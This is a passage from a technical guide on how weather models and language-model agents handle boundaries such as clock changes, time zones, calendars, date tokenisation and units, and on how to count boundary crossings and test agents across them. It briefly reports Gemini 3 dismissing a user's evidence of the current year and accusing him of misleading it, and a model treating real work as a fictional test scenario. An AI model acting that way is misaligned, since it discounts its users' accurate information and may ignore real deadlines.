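Other developers have abandoned the flat grid. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) continues to use spherical harmonics. The model in *(Sparse) Attention to the Details* (2026) uses HEALPix, which divides the sphere into cells of equal area. This avoids the distortion at the poles but can introduce new edges, because HEALPix groups its cells into 12 large faces. Yan, Hui and colleagues (2026) point out in *S3N* that existing models often process these faces separately. Their model instead scans the globe along spirals from pole to pole.

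Models that project the Earth onto a cube must join six faces. *Improving data-driven global weather prediction using deep convolutional neural networks* (2020), an early example, padded each face with cells from its neighbours. *StretchCast* (2026) checked its cube by following Typhoon Muifa across the border between two faces, and found no visible break in the forecast winds. A typhoon suits this test because its nearly circular shape makes distortion easy to see, but the check was only visual and covered one storm.

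Google's WeatherNext 3 does its main calculations on a mesh based on an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces. The mesh has no seam at the date line, and its points don't crowd together at the poles. But Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026), in *WeatherNext 3*, report faint hexagonal patterns that reflect the mesh. They also found false patterns in Antarctica, which they attribute to a lack of observations.

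A spherical design does not guarantee stability either. Fanny Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, ran nine models for two simulated years, feeding each forecast back in as the next input, and recorded when the most extreme values began to grow exponentially:

| Model | Design | When values began to grow exponentially |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Swin on a flat grid | Never |
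| Pangu-Weather | Swin on a flat grid | Never |
| SFNO | Spherical harmonics | Never |
| GraphCast | Mesh on the sphere | After 274 to 470 days, depending on the variable |
| FourCastNet | Flat Fourier transform | After 8 or 9 days |

The contrast between FourCastNet and SFNO fits the idea that flat geometry causes instability, but the two models also differ in size and other ways. Aurora and GraphCast are evidence against the idea. The team found that unstable models amplified small-scale noise while stable ones tended to remove it, and concluded that stability comes from a combination of factors. Geometry still affects where instabilities appear, since they often began in the Arctic, where the grid cells crowd together. A buyer should therefore ask for separate error figures near the poles and the map edge, because neither a spherical design nor a good global average shows that a model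 is accurate there.

### The day of the year

Weather models also receive the day of the year, which is circular. If it is given as a number from 1 to 365, the input jumps from 365 to 1 at New Year. Encoding the day as a cosine and sine can remove this jump but not correct a wrong date, and a model's forecast may depend more on the date than on the weather data.

Lehmann and colleagues gave Aurora and AIFS, the European weather centre's AI model, the actual weather of 1 January 2021 but set the date input to 1 June. Within days, both models' forecast temperatures had shifted to the seasonal pattern for June. If a forecasting system took its date from a GPS receiver that mishandled the April 2019 rollover and reverted to August 1999, a model like these could start from accurate April weather data and forecast late-summer weather.

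## Check what language-model agents do with dates, time zones and units

An agent built on a language model may have no date, or several that conflict, whereas a weather model has a fixed input for the date. The agent's date mistakes come from four sources, and each needs a different fix.

Suppose an assistant in New York has to book a call for 16:00 London time on Monday 22 March 2027. New York is only four hours behind London that week, so the call should start at 12:00 in New York.

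| Source of error | What the assistant does | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| It lacks the current time | Assumes the year is 2026 and books a Sunday | Supply the time |
| It has the rule but does not apply it | Can state when both countries change their clocks, but subtracts the usual five hours and books 11:00 | Make it look up both offsets for that date |
| It writes faulty code | Gives New York a fixed offset of −5 hours and books 11:00 | Test the code on dates near clock changes |
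| Its tools disagree | Sends "12:00" to a calendar that expects UTC, which books 08:00 | Attach a time zone to every value |

Two of these errors produce the same wrong time, so a tester can't identify the cause from the booking alone. The tester also needs the agent's code and a record of its tool calls.

### How an agent learns the time

A language model has no clock, and its training text stops at a cutoff date, so it needs an outside source for the current date. The surrounding software can put the date in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's message. The agent can also call a tool, such as a clock or a web search, or read the timestamps on messages, files and logs.

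Without any of these, the model relies on its training data, which may be old even in a new model. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* (2026) lists a cutoff of January 2025 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google released in May 2026.

A date in the prompt usually corrects the year a model states, but it may not correct everything that depends on the year. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked open models for the current year. They also gave the models openings such as "In 2022 there" and compared the probabilities of past-tense verbs with those of present and future ones. They treated the first year for which the past tense was less likely as the model's implied current year. Putting a target year in the prompt successfully changed the stated year in 94.6 per cent of cases and the implied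 year in 1.7 per cent. The experiment did not test whether this mismatch affects an agent's actions, but the mismatch is a reason not to treat a correct answer to "What year is it?" as proof that the agent will use the right year.

A model's account of where it got the date is also unreliable. In a demonstration by the AI company Opper, models from 2026 gave different answers for the current year, and one cited "real-time system context" as proof that it was 2024. Reading the prompt and the tool record is a safer way to find where the date came from.

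Changing the date in the prompt can also change answers that have nothing to do with dates. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models the same questions with different dates from 2024 in the system prompt. The gap between a model's scores on its best and worst dates averaged 2.5 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 7.75 on school mathematics. No date was consistently better. GPT-5.1, whose provider adds the date where users can't see it, varied by up to 4 points on one test over a week in December 2025.

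The gap between the best and worst of so many dates exaggerates the usual variation, which was about as large as the effect of rewording the system prompt. Boundary tests still need to account for this variation. If an agent scores three points lower on 1 January than on 31 December, the tester should also compare several ordinary pairs of days before attributing the drop to the new year.

### When a model disputes the year

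In the best-known case, Google's Gemini 3 would not accept that the year was 2025. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was trying the model a day before its release on 18 November 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025). The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* reports that it repeatedly dismissed his evidence and suggested that he was misleading it. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* explains that the model's training data ended in 2024 and that it had no internet connection at first. Once it could look up current information, it accepted the date and apologised.

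Karpathy had supplied the date and the model rejected it, so a missing date was not the only problem. The blog post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a similar problem in ordinary work, when the model was asked to edit a nonfiction newsletter. A summary of its reasoning showed it treating the text as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date". An agent that treats today's date as fiction could dismiss a real deadline as part of a test.

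An agent that assumes the wrong year can also misdiagnose a fault. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user who asked for help with a fault in a company's login system complains of being told repeatedly that the computer's date was wrong. An agent that made this mistake and had permission to set clocks could set a correct clock to the wrong date and cause the failures that the earlier inventories describe.

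In early 2026, the change of year caused errors in Google's AI Overviews, the automatic answers above its search results. Futurism, a technology news site, found that they gave answers saying 2027 was not next year. One answer gave the current year as 2025. Another correctly gave it as 2026 but listed 2028 as the next year, so supplying the date would not have been enough to prevent the errors. According to users' posts, the fault lasted well over a week.

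### How the time goes stale in a long session

A date in the prompt can become outdated during a session. Suppose a session starts at 23:50 on 31 December 2026 and the agent files an invoice under "this year" 40 minutes later. If the software has not updated the prompt, the invoice goes into 2026 instead of 2027. An agent that reads a time-zone offset or a price at the start of a session has the same problem and must decide whether to reuse the value or check it again.

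Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues tested that decision in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025). They built 1,864 conversations between a user and an agent, covering 76 situations from baggage rules to share prices. In each conversation, the agent has already used a tool, and the user then asks something that the earlier result could answer. They made three versions of each conversation, with different delays before the last question. The delays were about three seconds, three minutes and three hours for share prices, and about three minutes, three days and three months for baggage rules.

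At least five people judged each version, choosing whether the agent should answer directly or call the tool again. The team kept the 3,016 versions on which people clearly agreed. They scored each model by

½ × (share of "call again" cases where it called + share of "answer directly" cases where it did not).

A model that always calls the tool scores 50 per cent, as does one that never does or one that guesses.

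The team tested 18 models, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and open models from the Qwen, Llama and Ministral families. Without timestamps, the models could not see how much time had passed, and the best scored just above 55 per cent. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65 per cent. Difficulty subtracting times explains little of this, since stating the delay outright, as in "2 minutes passed", raised scores by at most 4 points.

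The models seem to have overlooked the time rather than miscalculated it. A timestamp appeared in the Qwen3 models' written reasoning in fewer than 4 per cent of cases. Models also called tools more often in conversations with more turns, even when Cheng and colleagues compared conversations with similar delays. An agent that judges a reading's age by the number of messages since it was taken would trust a reading from the night before if few messages had followed, and would recheck one from a minute ago if many had.

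The 65 per cent limit applies to models without special instructions. A general reminder to consider elapsed time hardly helped, but detailed rules with examples substantially improved o3 and o4-mini. Retraining on the human judgements produced large gains in all five open models tested, and these gains carried over to situations outside the training set. The problem therefore looks correctable, but suppliers have to show that they have corrected it.

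Newer agents are better at recovering the time when their tools leave traces of it. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* describes tests of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex with models from 2026, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. After a task, the experimenters asked the agent how long it had worked, and removed more information each time:

| What the agent had | Estimate of time spent |
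|---|---|
| The finished session and a tool that gave elapsed time | Right almost every time |
| The finished session and its ordinary tools | Wrong by a few per cent |
| The finished session with no tools | Slightly worse |
| Only a reconstructed transcript | Much worse |
| The same transcript without timestamps | Error about twice as large |

Many of the agents searched their own records for clues such as the dates in file listings. This works on an ordinary day. But a standard Linux file listing shows local time without a time zone, as in "Jun 25 21:41", so two files created an hour apart can show the same time on the night the clocks go back. An agent that subtracts one time from the other would conclude that no time had passed.

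The agents were worse at predicting how long a task would take. On a mixed set of tasks, Fable 5 overestimated by a factor of about three and Sol by about seven. An agent with estimates this far off cannot reliably plan a job to finish before a boundary, so the surrounding software should do the scheduling.

### Time zones: knowing the rule and not using it

Holtermann, Röttger and Lauscher (2025), in *Around the World in 24 Hours*, tested time zones with a dataset called GeoTemp. It has 332,928 questions about 289 places in 217 countries, which together cover 37 time zones. Each question gives a date in 2023, a time and a place, and then sets one of four tasks. The team tested eight open models: Llama 2 in three sizes, Llama 3 in two and Qwen2 in three. The largest Llama 3 model, with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), did best:

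| Task | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the time just given | Almost 100% | Not stated |
| Add some hours in the same place | Almost 100% | Not stated |
| Give the current time in a second place | 56.1% | 18.0% |
| Give the time in a second place some hours from now | 33.4% | 9.4% |

Not knowing the time zones explains only part of this. When the team asked directly for each place's offset from UTC, Llama 3 70B was right for 90 per cent of places. If its mistakes were spread evenly, it would have both offsets right for about 81 per cent of pairs (0.9 × 0.9). It could also add hours almost perfectly, but it correctly answered only a third of the questions that combined the two tasks.

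Adding the time zones to the question raised the model's score from 33.4 to 76.3 per cent. Most of the improvement came from places whose time zones the model could already state, so the added text mainly prompted it to use what it had learned. Holtermann and colleagues also examined 200 wrong answers to the hardest task. In 48 per cent, the model used the wrong offset for at least one place, and in 22 per cent it used the right offsets but miscalculated the difference.

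Another 25 per cent of the errors involved daylight saving time. The rule "New York is UTC−5" is wrong for almost two-thirds of the year. The direct questions covered only one offset per place, so they did not test whether a model had also learned when the offset changes. A better check would be to ask the model for the offset on a particular date, ideally one between the American and European clock changes.

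Llama 3 70B was also less accurate for less familiar places. It answered about 54 per cent of questions correctly for pairs of places whose names were fairly predictable to the model, and about 30 per cent for those with the least predictable names. So an agent that handles London and Tokyo well may still fail for a small port.

### How tokenisation can break up a date

A language model reads text in pieces called tokens. The program that splits the text, called a tokeniser, chooses pieces by how often they occur rather than by meaning, so it may cut a date in the wrong places. One tokeniser splits 20250312 (12 March 2025) into 202, 503 and 12, which joins the last digit of the year to the month.

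Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025), in *Date Fragments*, devised a score for this damage:

*F* = 0.10*s* + 0.10*d* + 0.05(*N* − *N*₀) + 0.30θ.

Here *s* is 1 if the tokeniser breaks up the year, month or day, and *d* is 1 if it loses the separators. *N* is the number of tokens, and *N*₀ is the number in an ideal split. The last term, θ, ranges from 0 when the two splits match to 1 when they share no tokens.

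The American-style date 10271606 (27 October 1606) should ideally split into 10, 27 and 1606, but Llama 3's tokeniser splits it into 102, 716 and 06. The number of pieces is right and there were no separators to lose, but the date's parts are broken and no piece matches the ideal split, so the score is 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40.

The team compared these scores with accuracy on 6,500 questions. Each question involved finding a fact for a given date, judging whether two dates were the same, or adding or subtracting time. The team tested nine open models with up to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and OLMo families, plus OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

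Accuracy tended to be lower where tokenisers split dates into more pieces, with a correlation of −0.61 across six models and four periods. GPT-4o-mini, for example, scored 70.5 per cent on dates from 2010 to 2025 but 58.2 per cent on later ones. The splitting may not be the cause, because dates after 2025 are rarer in training text and a model could do worse on them even with a perfect tokeniser.

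The comparison of formats is more useful because it changes how a date is written but not the date itself. GPT-4o-mini scored 71.2 per cent when dates had slashes, as in 14/03/2025, and 61.2 per cent when the same digits ran together. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tokenization, since run-together dates are harder to interpret for other reasons. But it supports the simple precaution of giving agents dates as 2027-03-22 instead of 20270322.

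Tokenisation probably matters less for an agent that works in English. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bhatia, Isa and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to 20 models, five languages and three calendars. In languages with little training text, such as Hausa, dates broken up by the tokeniser were the stronger predictor of errors. In languages with plenty of training text, models often answered correctly even when the tokeniser split dates into single digits, and a better predictor was how regularly the models' internal representations placed the years in order.

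### Converting between calendars, with and without code

Miao, Fu and Wei (2025) tested a harder conversion in *SPAN*. Some questions give a date in one calendar and ask for the date some days or weeks before or after it, expressed in another calendar. Others ask when a festival falls in a different year. Every question pairs the Gregorian calendar with the Chinese lunar, Islamic, Hebrew, Persian or Shaka (Indian) calendar.

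The 37,380 questions set the "current" date to 1 July of every fifth year from 1960 to 2060. The models tested were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. Their average accuracy was 34.5 per cent, and it fell sharply for future dates. Even that average may overstate the models' ability, because the correct answer to every yes-or-no question was "yes".

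The rules for converting a date are no harder for 2060 than for 2020, so the decline suggests that the models partly recalled published dates instead of calculating them. Most models also did better on festivals, whose dates appear often in print. Mazzia, Pollastrini and colleagues (2026) found a compatible pattern across ten languages in *Benchmarking Multilingual Temporal Reasoning in LLMs*. When the period changed, models got worse at tasks that relied on memory but not at those that relied on reasoning.

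Using code improved accuracy much more than longer reasoning did. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 averaged 59.29 per cent, and GPT-4o with web search averaged 43.69 per cent. The team then had GPT-4o write a short program that called a date-conversion tool. They ran the program and gave GPT-4o the result. This agent averaged 95.31 per cent and was about equally accurate for past and future dates. Its few errors came mainly from programs that failed to run or had faulty logic.

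The figure measures how well the agent used the tool, not whether the tool was right, because Miao and colleagues used the same tool to produce the reference answers. If the tool converted a date wrongly, the agent would still have scored a point. An example in the tool's documentation gives the lunar date of the 2025 Chinese New Year as 2025-01-29, which is the Gregorian date. The lunar date is the first day of the first month. The mistake may be only in the documentation, but this test could not have detected a similar one in the tool.

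Two tools that work correctly can also disagree about a date. In many countries, the start of an Islamic month depends on a sighting of the moon, so a tool that uses a fixed formula can differ by a day from one that follows official announcements. An agent that schedules a holiday closure with one tool and checks it with the other needs a rule about which to trust.

Wang and Dong (2026) found in *Measuring Iterative Temporal Reasoning with Time Puzzles* that access to code does not always help. Their puzzles ask for every date that meets several conditions, such as a weekday, a month in another calendar and the year of some event. Without tools, GPT-5 solved 49.3 per cent, and the other 12 models did much worse. GPT-5 reached 80.7 per cent when explicit dates replaced the indirect clues.

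In a smaller test on puzzles with one solution, letting GPT-5 run code made it less accurate on the indirect clues and barely changed its accuracy on the explicit ones. Code can calculate with a date but can't supply a missing fact or choose the right question. A scheduling agent has a similar problem when a user asks for "the morning after the clocks change", because it must first establish which country's clocks the user means.

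Agents also make ordinary coding mistakes like those in the 151 bugs from Python projects. For example, a program may take today's date from a server that runs on UTC. At 08:00 on a Tuesday in Auckland, it is still Monday in UTC, so a reminder for "tomorrow" would go out on Tuesday instead of Wednesday. The calculation is correct and the library works as documented, so only a test with a user far from UTC would reveal the fault.

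### Units

None of these benchmarks tests conversions between physical units, so they give no figure for how often agents confuse gallons with litres or pounds-force with newtons. GeoTemp's design suggests a way to find out, by testing the knowledge, the calculation and the action separately. Suppose one tool reports 500 US gallons of fuel and an order form expects litres:

1. Ask the agent how many litres are in a US gallon. The answer is 3.785.
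2. Ask it to convert 500 US gallons. The answer is about 1,893 litres.
3. Give it the two tools and the task without mentioning units, and read the number it enters on the form.
4. Repeat the third step with the unit missing from the first tool's output. The agent should now look up the unit or ask, because the number alone doesn't contain the answer.

An agent that passes the first two steps but enters 500 in the third fails to act on what it knows, as Llama 3 did with time zones. The fourth step shows whether the agent guesses when the information is missing.

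Agents that write code also often have to handle units of time. Python's clock function counts seconds since 1970, while JavaScript's counts milliseconds. The number 1,800,000,000 means 15 January 2027 in seconds but 21 January 1970 in milliseconds. An agent that passes a JavaScript value to Python's date function gets an error, because the year is far too large. An agent that passes a Python value to JavaScript's date function gets a valid but wrong date in 1970, with no warning.

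### Have date libraries solved the problem?

Capable agents with date libraries have arguably solved most of these problems. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, went from failing most calendar questions to answering 95 per cent correctly once it could write code and call a conversion tool. The coding agents of 2026 reported elapsed time almost perfectly when they had a clock. The poor results in GeoTemp and *Date Fragments* come from much older or smaller models without tools, and current agents would probably do far better on the same questions.

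But those questions tell the agent that it has a date problem to solve. During a crossing, the agent is usually doing some other job, and nobody mentions the time. The experiment by Cheng and colleagues comes closest to this situation, because the user's last question never mentions elapsed time. Most models made poor use of the timestamps they were given. But the experiment measures a single decision in a prepared conversation, and its models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may decide better.

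The test dates also miss most of the difficult moments. *SPAN*'s questions about days and weeks start from 1 July and move by at most ten weeks, so they never reach a Gregorian New Year or 29 February. More recent work such as *AgentTime* (2026) is about how well agents estimate and control their own running time, a different skill from handling a clock that jumps.

None of these studies tests what an agent does when its clock repeats an hour or a data feed changes units. The evidence therefore supports trusting a capable agent to calculate a date correctly when it uses a sound library and has the right inputs, but it doesn't show that the agent will notice when a calculation is needed. For example, an agent could correctly explain why 01:30 occurs twice on the night the clocks go back and still start the pump twice.

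## Estimate how often the training and test data crossed each boundary

An agent may be able to explain why 01:30 occurs twice when the clocks go back without ever having worked through that hour. Evaluators can check this by counting how often the training data and the test data crossed each boundary in the inventory. The two counts should be kept separate, because if only the training data crossed a boundary, the agent's performance there hasn't been measured.

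### How to count crossings

Each boundary needs its own rule for identifying crossings in the records. The table applies such rules to the log of a New York weather station from 1 January 2017 to 30 November 2026.

| Boundary | Sign of a crossing | Crossings in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Wind direction passes north | Successive readings differ by more than 180° | Probably thousands |
| Repeated autumn hour | Offset from UTC goes from −4 to −5 hours | 10 |
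| Skipped spring hour | Offset from UTC goes from −5 to −4 hours | 10 |
| 29 February | Local date | 2 |
| Rollover of a 10-bit GPS week | Week number falls | 1 |
| Leap second | Recording period includes a date on the official list | 0 |
| Antimeridian | Longitude changes by more than 180° | 0 |

The last leap second came at the end of 2016, so telemetry recorded since then contains none, even if it comes from a million devices.

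The raw records are the best place to count crossings, because cleaning can remove them. A database that allows one row per local time will discard the second 01:30 when clocks go back, and a script that deletes negative durations will delete those caused by a leap second. The count should also use the encoding that the agent received. A log kept in UTC won't show the repeated hour that an agent reading local time encountered.

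Simulators need a different check because some cannot produce certain boundaries at all. A simulator that gives every day 86,400 seconds cannot produce a leap second, and one with a flat map has no antimeridian. A simulator's settings can also exclude a boundary. If every episode starts on 1 June and lasts 30 days, even a million episodes contain no clock change. Test suites often fix the current date in the same way, as the calendar benchmark SPAN did with 1 July.

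A crossing counts as clean only if someone would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before accepting its finding of no harm. A pump controller that logs only the first start of the night will have a clean record even if the pump started twice.

### Why the size of a dataset says little

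If New York had 1,000 of these stations, their logs would hold 10,000 records of the repeated hour, but from only ten nights. If the stations shared software that mishandled the hour, they would all fail together.

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) illustrates the loss with an approximate formula for the effective sample size:

*N*ₑ = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

Here *N* is the number of rows, *m* is the average number of rows in each independent unit, and ρ is the correlation between rows in the same unit. With 600 rows, 20 per unit and a correlation of 0.6, the effective sample size is about 48.

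For the stations, the unit is a night, so *N* is 10,000 and *m* is 1,000. A correlation of 0.1 gives an effective sample size of 99, and a correlation of 0.6 gives 17. If the stations always succeed or fail together, the effective sample size is 10, the number of nights. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the same limit for test questions, where a cluster of perfectly correlated questions counts as a single observation. Since the correlation is rarely known, the number of nights is the safer figure.

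If a team sets aside a random tenth of all nights for testing, there is also about a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) that the test set will include none of the ten nights. Splitting individual records at random would put some from each night in both the training and test sets, but the test would then measure how the model performs on nights that were also in its training data.

### The chance of drawing the hour at random

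A year has 8,760 hours, and one of them is the second pass through 01:00 to 01:59. The chance that *n* random draws include it at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/8,760)ⁿ.

A test set of 1,000 hours drawn at random from a year has about an 11 per cent chance of including a particular hour. Raising that chance to 95 per cent takes about 26,000 random draws, three times the number of hours in the year, while a tester who picks the hour deliberately needs only one.

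Even an episode drawn from the night the clock goes back may not cross the boundary. An agent that starts work at the second 01:30 and stops at 02:00 did not start the pump at the first 01:30, so it cannot make the mistake of starting it twice. To cross the boundary, the agent has to be running before the clock goes back and still be running afterwards.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose the agent has come through *n* crossings without a failure. If it fails at each crossing with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives

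*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet had a particular complication, and gave it for samples larger than 30.

| Clean crossings | Failure rate could still be | Rule of three |
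|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

The number *n* has to be the number of crossings. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, notes that the rule also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one age or gender. The New York log covers about 87,000 hours. If the agent failed in none of them, the rule would put its overall failure rate below about one in 29,000 hours. But only ten of those hours were the repeated hour, so the agent could still fail during it about a quarter of the time.

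The 5 per cent means that an agent with a failure rate above the limit would produce such a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. It does not mean that the rate has a 95 per cent probability of being below the limit, because that probability also depends on what the assessor believed beforehand.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result should change such a belief. The paper is about harmful outputs, but the arithmetic applies to other failures too. Suppose the failure rate is either 1 per cent or 0.5 per cent. It takes 138 clean trials to halve the odds of the higher rate and 458 to cut them to a tenth.

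A test needs far fewer trials when faulty systems fail it much more often than sound ones. In one of Kaur's examples, a faulty system fails 90 per cent of the time and a sound one 10 per cent, so a single clean run divides the odds of a fault by nine. Many boundary faults in ordinary code cause failures even more consistently. The faulty week check in GPSD, for example, would fail on every affected date, so one test using such a date could expose it. The rule of three matters more for the language model in an agent, because the model can behave differently each time.

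Engineers have long used zero-failure testing to decide how many runs to require. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) allows for the possibility that developers have already tuned a system to pass. If a supplier adjusted an agent until it handled the ten recorded nights, those nights no longer count toward *n*.

### When repeated runs are not independent

The rule of three assumes that the crossings are independent trials. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, consider this reasonable when the events are rare and the system and its surroundings return to their starting state between events. Their *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) lists reasons to doubt it. One failure can corrupt a program's internal state and cause the next, and inputs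 that cause failures can come one after another. An agent that keeps its memory between tests has the first problem, and thirty tests that replay the same night have something like the second.

Their model adds one number, λ, the probability that a failure follows a failure. The chance of *n* clean runs becomes

(1 − *p*) × (1 − (1 − λ)*p* / (1 − *p*))ⁿ⁻¹.

For a system that fails 10 per cent of the time, the chance of 30 clean runs depends heavily on λ:

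| λ | Chance of 30 clean runs |
|---|---|
| 0.1 (independent runs) | 4% |
| 0.9 | 65% |
| 1 | 90% |

When λ is 1, every run turns out like the first, so 30 clean runs are worth no more than one.

Repeated runs of a language-model agent can look independent because its answers vary. They still share a date, a prompt and a set of tools, so they say little about other scenarios. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. With *M* scenarios drawn at random and *N* runs of each, the variance of the average success rate is

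(τ² + *v*/*N*) / *M*,

where τ² is the variance between scenarios and *v* is the average variance of a single run within a scenario. More runs shrink only the second term.

Suppose an agent always succeeds in half of all possible crossing scenarios and succeeds 60 per cent of the time in the rest. Then τ² is 0.04 and *v* is 0.12. Running ten scenarios 100 times each gives a standard error of 6.4 percentage points, while running 100 scenarios once each gives 4 points with a tenth of the runs. As Milletarì and Kundu also point out, more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. If every scenario takes place in New York, for example, repeating them will not show how the agent performs in Samoa.

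### Reading about a boundary and acting through one

Language models have probably read thousands of pages about daylight saving time, but reading about a clock change is different from having experience of acting during one. *Synatra* (2024), which deals with agents that use websites, distinguishes direct demonstrations, which pair a state with the action to take in it, from indirect knowledge such as tutorials, whose steps are not tied to anything the agent has observed. An article about the repeated hour is like a tutorial, whereas a record of an agent that saw 01:30 twice, checked its earlier actions and left the pump alone is a demonstration.

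Training a model on descriptions can change its behaviour. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that a fictional chatbot, Pangolin, speaks German. When they prompted the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German.

But the effect was unreliable in the original experiments. In *Taken out of context* (2023), GPT-3 was trained in the standard way on descriptions of seven chatbots. It then performed the chatbots' tasks correctly at most 6 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent before training. Models also recalled descriptions more reliably than they acted on them. GPT-3 is an old model, and larger versions did better, so the 6 per cent figure is weak evidence about current agents.

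More recent work still finds that models can work out the right action without reliably taking it. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Gemma 2 27B had to use a standard formula to choose repeatedly between options with uncertain rewards. It worked out the best option correctly in 89 per cent of its explanations but did not reliably choose it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that write a correct algorithm and then fail to carry it out. Running the algorithm as code avoids this problem.

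Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) made the largest of these comparisons in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*. They gave 18 systems the same situations from simulated households, customer service and other settings, and asked separately about the facts and the next action. For the six most accurate systems, 73 to 85 per cent of wrong actions came in situations where the system had answered every factual question correctly. When the researchers changed the stated policy, systems read the change correctly but acted on it in only 22 to 72 per cent of cases. This resembles a change of unit, where the agent must follow the new specification instead of its habit.

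Seventeen of the 18 were fast systems that choose an action without first reasoning in writing. The exception, GPT-6.1, chose correctly 88 per cent of the time, and many of the errors counted against it in the simulators were equally good moves missing from the answer key. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning also narrowed the gap for a smaller model but did not close it. In three of its failures, that model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way, then moved into the wall. The study tested only that model, in one small grid world.

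None of these experiments involved a clock change or a switch of units. They suggest that reading helps, especially if the agent can turn what it has read into code, but they do not show that reading can replace practice. It is safer to record text about a boundary separately and count it as zero crossings. Few suppliers can say how many demonstrations a model's training included. When a supplier cannot, the entry for training should be "unknown".

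### How an average hides a rare failure

An agent that is always wrong in the repeated hour but right the rest of the year scores 99.99 per cent for the year, which rounds to 100 per cent.

Averages can also hide more ordinary failures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions were grouped into 136 families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family, they averaged 86 per cent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4. All five reached 100 per cent when a success on any of several tries counted, so they were able to answer correctly but did not do so every time.

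These figures do not estimate how often agents fail at ordinary work, because Kelly and colleagues built the families from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong. Of the remaining errors, 73 per cent involved visual perception. The models also answered single questions instead of acting over time. Still, the exam shows that a model with a high average score can be far from dependable, even on easy tasks.

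But consistency scores can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose two agents each average 97 per cent on 100 scenarios. The first fails each scenario 3 per cent of the time, so it passes all four of four tries in about 89 per cent of cases. The second always fails the same three scenarios and passes the rest, so it still scores 97 per cent when all four tries must succeed. The second agent looks more reliable, but if those three scenarios are clock changes, it will fail at every clock change.

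How an agent reaches a correct result also matters. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures separately whether an agent's outcomes agree between runs and whether its actions agree. An agent might start the pump once in each of two runs, in one because it checked its record of earlier starts and in the other because a slow tool delayed it past the second 01:30. Only the run in which it checked its record gives a reason to expect success next year.

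A supplier should therefore report the number of separate crossings and the number of failures for each boundary. A buyer who reads "no failures in three autumn clock changes" can work out that the failure rate at the repeated hour could still be as high as 63 per cent. "99.99 per cent accurate" sounds stronger, but a buyer can't work out that limit from it.

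## Build tests that carry a running agent across the boundary

If the records contain too few crossings, testers can create more by changing the clock, the satellite signal or the map. Many of the faults in the inventory appear only in a system that was already running before the crossing, so a test that only shows the agent an unusual date will miss them.

### The procedure

The basic technique is boundary-value testing, in which programmers test values just below, at and just above a limit. For a medicine dispenser that must refuse doses less than six hours apart, they would test intervals of 5 hours 59 minutes, 6 hours, and 6 hours 1 minute. If a programmer had written "more than" six hours instead of "at least" six hours, only the 6-hour test would fail.

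A test of a running agent adds a history and an aftermath:

1. Choose one boundary from the inventory and write down its exact time in UTC, or its exact position or value.
2. Decide what will count as correct behaviour.
3. Pick instants just before, at and just after the boundary, and plan work for the agent at each.
4. Copy the system into an isolated environment, with duplicate databases and simulated machinery.
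5. Start the agent well before the boundary and give it ordinary work.
6. Let the clock run through the boundary at normal speed, without restarting anything.
7. Keep the agent running, then inspect its later actions and the records it wrote.
8. Repeat the run on an ordinary date as a control.

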